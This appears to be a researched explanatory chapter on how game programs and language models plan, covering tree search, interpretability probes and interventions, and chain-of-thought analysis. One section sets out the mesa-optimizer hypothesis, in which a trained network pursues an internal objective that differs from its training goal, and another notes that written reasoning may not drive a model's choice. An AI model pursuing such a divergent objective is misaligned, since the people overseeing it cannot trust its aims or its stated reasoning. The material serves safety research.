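After training AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, Silver and colleagues entered it in a tournament of Go programs with five seconds per move. They also entered its network without search, playing the move to which it gave the highest prior probability. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The full program reached 5,185 and the network alone 3,055. But the network alone was only 89 points behind the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which used search and ran on 176 graphics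 processors.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for two chess programs, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, with 400 simulations per move when search was on. Go and chess ratings use different pools of players, so only the chess rows can be compared with each other.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With tree search |
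|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not tested | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A value network rates positions rather than moves, so a program using one to play has to try each legal move and compare the resulting positions, which is a search one move deep. On a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, AlphaZero solved 56.1% with its policy network alone and 95.6% with tree search, while Leela went from 88.6% to 99.6%. The one-move search accounts for about a third of AlphaZero's gain and just over a fifth of Leela's.

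These comparisons may understate what a policy could do by itself. Ruoss and colleagues point out that engine designers tune their networks for quick evaluations within a search, perhaps making them less accurate. The searching player also runs its network hundreds of times per move, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation that a larger network could use without search.

### Yesterday's search in today's policy

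Switching off the search does not remove its influence, because the network learned from it. AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and played against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. Training then adjusted the network's priors towards the share of simulations that each move had received, and its values towards the results of the games. The improved network guided the next round of searches. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimized

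(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's value, π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave move a, and p(a) is the network's prior for it. For example, if a move has a prior of 1% but receives 60% of the visits, training pushes its prior towards 60%. The next search in a similar position then starts with that move near the top of its list.

AlphaGo Zero's loop, unlike the policy gradient, gives every legal move a target, including moves that the search examined but the program did not play. The search still has to try a move before it can recommend it, and 1,600 simulations are too few to reach a move with a prior of one in 10,000 when values are equal. Silver and colleagues therefore mixed random noise into the priors for the current position during training, with a weight of 25%. If such a move receives a tenth of the noise, its prior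 rises to about 0.025, and in the two-move case the search would then try it after about 40 simulations. Any single search is unlikely to give a particular move that much noise, but the first training run included 4.9 million games.

After three days of this training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and eventually preferred some previously unknown variations. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

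AlphaGo Zero's policy repeated what training had reinforced, and search had chosen what to reinforce. A move that once took 1,600 simulations to find could therefore later be the network's immediate choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle in a later program, MuZero, where search improves the training targets and training improves future search. Even if policies only repeat reinforced behaviour, we learn little from this about whether their strategies are new unless we also know how training found them.

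Leela's network has not learned to play some winning moves that its training search finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the network favoured the winning move but the final output did not. When they ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, the winning move received 93.1% of the visits on average. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, while the network usually chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues trace this to a learned bias towards safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions, which probably never came up in training.

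The selection of puzzles favours the search. The set includes only puzzles in which the network finds each later move once the earlier ones have been played, so the search mainly had to get past the first move. Even so, the puzzles show a policy extending a habit to positions where a search would have corrected it.

### Copying a search engine

In their main experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained a new policy entirely on evaluations from a chess engine that uses search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would take about 8,864 days to compute without parallel processing. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the program runs the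 transformer on each legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate, without simulating any replies.

The program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles, each of which required the whole correct sequence of moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the transformer must have generalized. Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per move, solved 99.8% and finished 412 points higher in a tournament between programs. Ruoss and colleagues consider this kind of training unlikely to produce a player much better than its teacher. Their experiment shows that a policy can apply a search engine's skill in new positions, but it doesn't test whether the policy could find strategies that the engine would miss.

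The program had a weakness in positions it was already winning. Several moves could have an estimated chance of winning of almost 100%, and because the program kept no plan from one move to the next, it sometimes switched between different ways of giving checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all scored above 99%, so the player that earned the grandmaster rating did use some search.

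Another test varied the number of layers in a smaller version while keeping the number of parameters the same. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, but fell to 79.5% with thirty-two. Extra layers could help a network imitate a search, but in this test there was no further benefit beyond sixteen.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela project, aims for playing strength rather than copying a search engine faithfully. In one example, the network finds a long king march that grandmaster Nigel Short once played. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's transformers play better than their own at a similar size, with less computation. The gap between their transformer and Stockfish is therefore not a fixed limit on what a chess policy can learn.

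### Where planning helps MuZero

Experiments with MuZero separate the benefit of search during training from its benefit during play. MuZero resembles AlphaGo Zero but does not need the rules of the game for its simulations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how it learns a world model that predicts only what matters for planning, such as rewards and values. A simulated step in its search need not represent the whole next position.

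In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and controlling simulated bodies. The versions differed in what they used deep search for. On the researchers' scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

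| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, plus choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Search during training made a far larger difference than search in the final test, which was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Looking just two steps ahead during training produced a reasonably good policy, even in Go and Sokoban.

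Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether planning helps in unfamiliar situations, where planners are commonly said to have the advantage. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game, then gave it new mazes, some of a different type. Searching with the learned world model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Replacing that model with the game's own simulator helped more, particularly for agents that had trained on few mazes, but performance levelled off well below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved.

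The search relied on trained values and priors as well as the world model, so an exact model was not enough for good scores. In another test, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with *breadth-first search*, which examines every move at one depth before going deeper, regardless of the priors. Scores collapsed, even with the exact simulator. They attribute this to value estimates being least accurate for moves the policy rarely made, so that a search that ignored the priors often used misleading values.

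The robot with 27 plans avoids this problem because it can simulate every plan to the end. A planner that has to stop early must rely on estimates, and a learned estimate may generalize no better than a policy does. Hamrick and colleagues add that if the policy and values generalize to a new situation, it is unclear whether planning with a model is needed there.

### Search with a language model

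Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, applied the same test to a transformer with the same design as Google's Gemini language models, but trained only on text about board games. Given a chess position and a move in text form, it can write down the next position, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning after each. It therefore supplies the policy, the values and the world model. Like Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, it learned from estimates made by game engines.

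The model alone had an estimated chess rating of 2,923. Adding tree search raised this to 2,988 with 100 simulations, 3,157 with 1,000 and 3,209 with 2,000. These ratings do not account for time, since the larger searches would be too slow for the fast games the scale is based on. The search relied on the model's own knowledge of the rules. Even on randomly generated boards unlike those in normal games, the model wrote down the next position correctly 99.6% of the time. For the board game Hex, the model was not trained well enough to track positions, so Schultz and colleagues had to supply the rules through a game engine.

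The researchers also trained a version of the model to write out the search itself within a single answer, without a separate search program. Its training texts contained search trees, with the values of later positions carried back to earlier ones. An instruction in the prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look, and the model played better with larger searches. In one position, it initially favoured a move to d6. After following its three best moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

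*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which 27 general-purpose language models played a version of four-in-a-row. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, played at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, the same network considered more continuations in its chain of thought and won more often. But across the models whose full reasoning the researchers could examine, the choice of move depended mostly on the first step of the written search rather than on deeper steps.

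### What board games leave out

Board games have exact rules, which AlphaGo Zero used to simulate moves and score finished games. MuZero and Schultz and colleagues' chess model did not use the rules inside the search, but they learned from huge numbers of games or positions that followed the rules perfectly. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no comparable experience to learn from.

The list of moves is also fixed. AlphaGo Zero's network has 362 outputs, one for each of the board's 361 points and one for passing. Move 37 surprised experts, but it was a legal move that any player could have considered. Go can therefore be used to test whether a program finds new combinations of moves, but not whether it would find a new kind of step.

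Finally, the rules of a game determine who has won, so training on the result corrects the network however badly it misjudges a position. Schultz and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to design good value estimates for general conversation, where no rule determines a winner. If a checker sometimes rewarded bad plans, a loop like AlphaGo Zero's would train the policy to suggest them, and the next search would start from those suggestions.

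## Planning found inside game networks that run without a search program

When researchers switch off a game program's tree search, the network could still be searching within its own computation. Its moves can't show whether it is, because a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same moves. Researchers therefore examine the network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute between input and output.

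One tool is a *probe*, a small separate model that learns to predict some fact from the activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is a list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe has learned for answer k. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. To find out whether a robot's network holds information about the robot's next turn, a researcher could record g at thousands of moments, note which way the robot turned afterwards, and fit weights for "left" and "right".

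A successful probe can mislead in two ways. The probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers check that similar probes do worse when trained on the raw input or on a copy of the network with random parameters. The network may also hold information it never uses. For example, a probe might read the colour of the walls from the robot's activations even though the colour doesn't affect where the robot drives.

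An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The researcher changes some activations partway through a run, lets the network continue, and watches what it does. If adding the weights for "left" to g makes the robot turn left, the probe has found something that affects behaviour. Researchers can also set activations to zero, or replace them with activations from a run on a different input.

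### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* describes a network called DRC that plays this game and makes good use of extra thinking time. DRC's memory has a place for every square of the board. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers update this memory three times before each move, and the memory carries over to the next move. The DeepMind researchers trained DRC with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, without a world model or search results to copy. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set.

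In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself in the network's activations. They guessed that the network might store, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if no push was coming. They made a similar guess about the agent's own steps onto each square. Probes that used only the 32 activations one layer holds for a square predicted these directions far better than probes that used the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

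The probes also showed the routes developing over successive updates. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at the same time. In some levels, the network first marked a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These are selected examples. Bush and colleagues also tested 1,000 games in which they made the agent stand still for the first five steps, and the plan read by the probes predicted the agent's later behavior steadily better over those steps.

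To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally took the short route. To steer it onto the long route, they added the weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for a direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They ran 200 levels of each type, made by varying 25 designs, and repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

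| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked often enough to suggest that simply disturbing the short route sometimes sends the agent the other way. But the probe weights worked much more often in every row, so the network's record of future moves influences what the agent does.

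A recent experiment partly reproduced these findings. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans. The agents had no internet access. Du and Chung had divided the earlier paper into 11 findings, and the agents recovered 75.8% of them on average. They did better at finding suitable probes than at interventions, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. The check is not fully independent, because Chung worked on both papers and the first paper may have been in the language models' training data.

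### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and tested it on standard levels, including hard ones. Six extra steps of thinking time raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, the agent without it put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

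The agent also often walked in a small circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though each move reduced its reward by 0.1 points. The plan that the probes decoded improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other games. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Training had apparently reinforced walking in circles because it gave the network time to improve its plan.

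Interventions were less reliable on hard levels than on the levels Bush and colleagues had built. Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent push a box in a chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Most failures seem to have come from pushes that would have trapped the box, so other information in the network could outweigh the change.

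The researchers concluded with low confidence that DRC does not search, in the sense of comparing several plans by their predicted value. Their probes found no representation of how good each plan was. The thinking time DRC needed for a level also didn't match the amount of work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. They said the network might still be searching but judging plans in a different way.

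### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the procedure in the network's weights. They found that parts of the memory, which they call *path channels*, each stand for movement in one direction. A high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

Suppose a box is four squares to the left of its target. The network first raises the "box right" value at the box and next to the target. At each update, one set of weights copies the high value one square further right from the box, and another copies it one square further left from the target. The two pieces of route soon meet. If there is a wall in between, the network puts a negative value there, and the same weights copy it back along the route, erasing the last few steps. The weights that start a turn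 up or down are weaker, so a route usually turns only where it can't continue straight. If two directions compete for the same square, each lowers the other's value until only the stronger is left.

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 of them had stored from earlier steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. They also found the copying weights and the competition between directions in four more networks trained separately.

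The copying weights contain part of a world model, since they encode which square a push leads to. The values in the path channels also help evaluate plans, which may be why the earlier search for a separate plan value failed. But these values don't reflect a route's length, although the agent lost reward for every step in training. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. It therefore builds, discards and chooses between routes without predicting each one's total reward, whereas the planner with 27 plans does predict it. Whether this counts as search depends on whether the definition requires such a prediction.

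This result at least shows that a learned policy can do more than repeat move sequences that earned a reward. The agent solved levels it had never seen, and training had reinforced a procedure for putting routes together.

### Look-ahead in a chess policy

Unlike the Sokoban agent, the chess network Leela learned from a tree search. Its policy, like AlphaGo Zero's, was trained to reproduce the search's visit counts. Look-ahead inside Leela is therefore weaker evidence than the Sokoban agent about what model-free training can produce, but it does show whether a network trained to copy the results of search can learn to do some of the searching itself.

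In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found the first evidence that a chess network can look ahead without a search program. They studied Leela's policy network, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, which lets researchers change its activations for one square at a time. Their test set had about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves in one forward pass but a weaker version doesn't. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second, after the opponent's reply.

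For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a second board with a small change, such as a missing piece, that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing the activations of a single square with those from the changed board. The square where the *third* move would land was unusually important for Leela's choice of *first* move. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the largest effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

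Jenner and colleagues also found a part of Leela's attention that often passes information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this link to zero reduced the probability Leela gave the correct first move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of Leela with random parameters. These results apply to difficult puzzles that Leela solves, and the researchers didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

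Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Disturbing the activations for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as expected if it were weighing both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though probes read the seventh with low accuracy. The network used different parts for different kinds of position, and the link that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the line led to checkmate. Cruz acknowledges that these results can't be used to distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

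*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a newer Leela network's activations into thousands of simpler features. On average, the features that mattered most for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by only about 7%. This is consistent with a network that works out several moves in parallel, and some of the paper's examples again show look-ahead. But a network that applied separate rules of thumb to different moves might also show little overlap.

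### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move Leela plays. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 chess puzzles in which a middle layer favors the winning move but the final output doesn't. They found these "forgotten puzzles" by applying Leela's output stage to its middle layers, which shows what the network would play if the later layers changed nothing.

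They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these positions. The third move's destination was again unusually important, and the same attention link carried information back to the first move. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved. So the look-ahead mostly worked even though the network chose the wrong move. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's own value output was higher after the winning move than after the move Leela chose, so a search just one move deep would have ranked the winning move above Leela's choice.

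The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats, which fits the bias towards safe play that Sandmann and colleagues blame for the forgotten puzzles. To test this explanation, they found the change in activations that made the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations the opposite way near the end of the network. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift let it solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before.

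The change uncovered answers that some layers had already found, and also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Chess puzzles often reward attacking moves, so making the network play more aggressively should help even where look-ahead had found nothing. The final layers can also improve play. In a tournament between the layers' preferred moves, the last layer raised the network's rating from 1,670 to 2,268.

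Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer network. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a quieter capture 35.8%. Switching off a feature that registered one of White's own defensive pawns raised the checkmate's probability to 90.6%. The pawn has no bearing on the checkmate, but it seems to have made the network put too much weight on defence.

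### The older hypothesis of learned optimizers

AI safety researchers had considered planning inside trained networks before anyone found it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle only because a person designed it to, and it doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that meets the definition a *mesa-optimizer*.

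"Risks from Learned Optimization" raises the concern that a network's internal objective could differ from the one used in training. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and both would earn the same reward. In a building with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would skilfully plan routes to the wrong objects.

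Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) argue that their Sokoban agent settles whether goal-directed mesa-optimizers exist. They point to its planning procedure and to the values in its path channels, which differ from the training reward because they leave out the penalty for each step. This difference is harmless, since the agent still tends to take short routes. The case for calling the agent a mesa-optimizer is good if a preference for routes that reach targets counts as an objective represented inside the network, but weaker if the network has to score whole plans against that objective.

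The Leela results complicate the hypothesis in another way. Hubinger and colleagues expected a mesa-optimizer's internal objective to determine what its behaviour aims at. They also assumed that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, though they noted that this assumption needed more work. In Leela, learned preferences sometimes override look-ahead. A researcher who had identified only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in most of the forgotten puzzles. Finding a planning mechanism shows that a network can plan, but predicting its behaviour also requires knowing when other parts of the network override that mechanism.

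### Small boards and familiar moves

Both networks' designs suit their games. DRC stores memory for every square and applies the same weights everywhere, so it only has to learn once how to extend a route by one square. Leela has a token for every square, and its input includes which squares a piece could reach from each one. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a more standard network and in a simplified Pac-Man game. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

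The Sokoban agent trained on 10 × 10 boards with four boxes, but its procedure also works on some larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage so that it could play on boards of other sizes, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions. On simple boards with one long zigzag path, it succeeded up to a width of 15 squares and failed from 16 upwards, however long it was given to compute. In the later study, strengthening the copying weights by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, so some failures on large boards may occur because routes fade as they grow.

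As with tree search on a board game, all the plans in these studies are combinations of familiar moves. The Sokoban probes could detect a new route but not a new kind of step, because they labeled each square with one of four directions or "never".

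## Whether language models plan ahead, inside the network and in written reasoning

A language model could plan inside a forward pass, by working towards a later word much as Leela's network looks ahead to its own next move, or in a chain of thought, by comparing options in writing. Planning inside a forward pass leaves no written record, so researchers look for it in the activations or set problems that the model has to answer immediately. Researchers with access to a chain of thought can read it, but the model's final choice may not depend on what it wrote.

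### A rhyme chosen before the line

A model completing a rhyming couplet could pick the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or pick it first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which method is used by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the model's activations down into simpler features, many of which match a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

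Interventions showed that the model used its features for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", when writing a line of a poem. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself. When they tried a similar change at each position, it had an effect only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also strengthened features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

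So the model had a target and chose earlier words to fit it. The experiment doesn't show that it worked out a whole line for each candidate and compared the results, as the robot's planner does with its 27 plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may sometimes write without planning ahead.

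*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. Something inside the model must cause it to produce a particular word later, and it must also shape the words in between so that the later word fits. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already have "Austin" active, but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this doesn't count as planning. "Someone who handles financial records is" is a better test, because the model should write "an" only if it is going to produce "accountant".

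They tested such sentences on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the failures. This only requires planning one word ahead, though, and when the same models completed couplets, they often chose a rhyme early but seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

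Studies of rhyme planning in other models have had mixed results. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. In another, inserting a word's features at the line break made the model start the new line with that word in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Yet *What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of planning even in the smallest models it covered.

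Part of the disagreement is about where in the text to look for planning. In *What's the plan?*, interventions on the last word of the first line worked in every model, but interventions on the line break worked only in some, including Claude Haiku and two Gemma models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. A small model may attend to the first line's last word when it needs a rhyme, which would fit Jacopin's results. An intervention that works at that word is weak evidence of planning by itself, because changing the activations there would also redirect a model that improvises. Jacopin also used a different method from Anthropic's to find features. He reads his results as a limit on how far the original finding extends rather than a refutation.

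### How many steps fit into one forward pass

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a puzzle that let them set the exact number of planning steps. In the robot example, several corridors lead out of a hall, each a chain of the same number of rooms. The model gets a shuffled list of which rooms connect and the name of the last room in one corridor, where the charger is. It must name the first room on the way there, without a chain of thought. The corridors all look alike from the hall, so the model has to follow the connections, for example by tracing them back from the charger.

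The researchers trained each model on a single corridor length and gave it only the correct answers. They counted a length as solved if the model reliably beat guessing with at least one number of corridors, which is a generous standard.

| Model | Preparation | Longest corridor solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 rooms |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Further training | 3 |
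| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off | Solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models could handle many more corridors, but not much longer ones. Finding the method seems to be harder than carrying it out. Models trained on corridors of up to five rooms did better than chance on corridors of up to eight, although training directly on six, seven or eight rooms never got any model above chance. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also cite an earlier experiment in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one forward pass. Those transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems, so they could learn the short ones first and extend the method, whereas a model trained only on long corridors gets no credit for tracing part of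 one.

Practice on short problems makes the long ones feasible, as in the earlier calculation with six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. Real tasks usually contain more hints than these corridors, as the researchers acknowledge, so the numbers in the table don't apply directly to writing code or proving theorems.

When the researchers trained models to write out the tracing, room by room, the models solved corridors of 20 rooms after only 20 training updates. On broader tasks, too, most of the gain in ability since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a forward pass, according to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures what models can do without a chain of thought. Redwood treats its figures as a lower bound on unwritten reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that, for tasks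 whose steps must be done in sequence, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens.

### What the network knows before it writes

If a model worked out its answer before writing a justification, the answer should be readable from its activations early in the chain of thought. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes on activations from 12 kinds of task. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning.

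In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the written count reached the last digit, when it rose above 90%, even though the whole sequence was in the prompt and the model could in principle have known the answer from the start. In another task, the model had to say whether a chain of links connects two points. The probes could predict the answer only after the written reasoning followed a complete path or loop. On easier questions, the probes could roughly predict the answer from the first few words, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching rather than to a finished plan.

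A probe can miss information that the network stores in an unexpected form, but the models' behaviour also supports the probe results. Without a chain of thought, the models did little better than guess on the counting and linking tasks. For problems like these, they rely on the written steps, and the network seems to plan only a step or so beyond what it has written.

### Search trees from games of four-in-a-row

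Chen and colleagues used their four-in-a-row tournament to examine what kind of planning the written steps contain. Players could fill any empty square on a 4 by 9 board, and each pair of the 27 models played four games. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the companies release only summaries of the reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete chains of thought.

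The researchers used GPT-5 to convert each chain of thought into a search tree. The first level holds the model's candidate moves, the second holds the opponent's predicted replies, and so on. To check the conversion, the researchers drew 140 trees by hand. Three quarters of GPT-5's versions matched these exactly, and the rest typically differed by one move.

The models' deepest line averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 moves, counting each player's turn as one move. An earlier study estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead. The comparison is rough because that study inferred people's depth from the moves they played, whereas the models' depth was taken from what they wrote. Models that considered more first moves tended to win more games. Among models that considered the same number of first moves, those that looked deeper did no better.

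Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from the tree that came before it. They gave every position s a score h(s), based mainly on how many unfinished lines each side had, and combined the scores along the tree:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · V(s′)

Here s′ is the next position in the tree if the model picks the highest V on its turns and the opponent picks the lowest. At the end of a line, V(s) is just h(s). With γ = 1, only the positions at the ends of the lines count, as in a full search. With γ = 0, the model judges each move only by the position directly after it.

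For example, suppose move A leads to a position with a score of 3, but the opponent has a reply that lowers it to −5. Move B leads to a score of 1, which the best reply lowers to 0. The value of A is then 3 − 8γ and the value of B is 1 − γ, so a player with γ below about 0.29 prefers A, even after writing down the reply that refutes it.

For all 13 models with enough data, the best-fitting γ was close to 0. When the shallow rule (γ = 0) and the full search (γ = 1) gave different predictions and one of them was right, the shallow rule was right 1,236 times and the full search 512 times. The result depends somewhat on how one scores a position. With a more general scoring method, γ was still 0 in ten cases, but it was 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and either 0.21 or 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B, depending on its reasoning effort. At 0.44, a player would choose B in the example.

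### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A tree can predict a move without having caused it, so Chen and colleagues deleted some paragraphs from the written reasoning of three models and had each model choose again immediately after reading the rest. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, because otherwise the model could have just repeated it.

| What else they deleted | Turns in which the move changed |
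|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| Everything about the rejected move with the most discussion | 0.0% to 1.2% |
| Everything about the chosen move except paragraphs that simulate only the model's own first move | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that simulate only the opponent's reply | 2.1% to 3.7% |

The reasoning about the chosen move clearly mattered, but its shallowest part was almost enough to bring the original choice back. However, a paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a verdict, such as "this looks strong", that the model reached by looking further ahead. Deleting the deeper paragraphs afterwards would not remove their influence on that verdict. The predictions from the search trees are some evidence against this possibility, because the full-search rule should have been more accurate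 if the verdicts reflected deeper moves.

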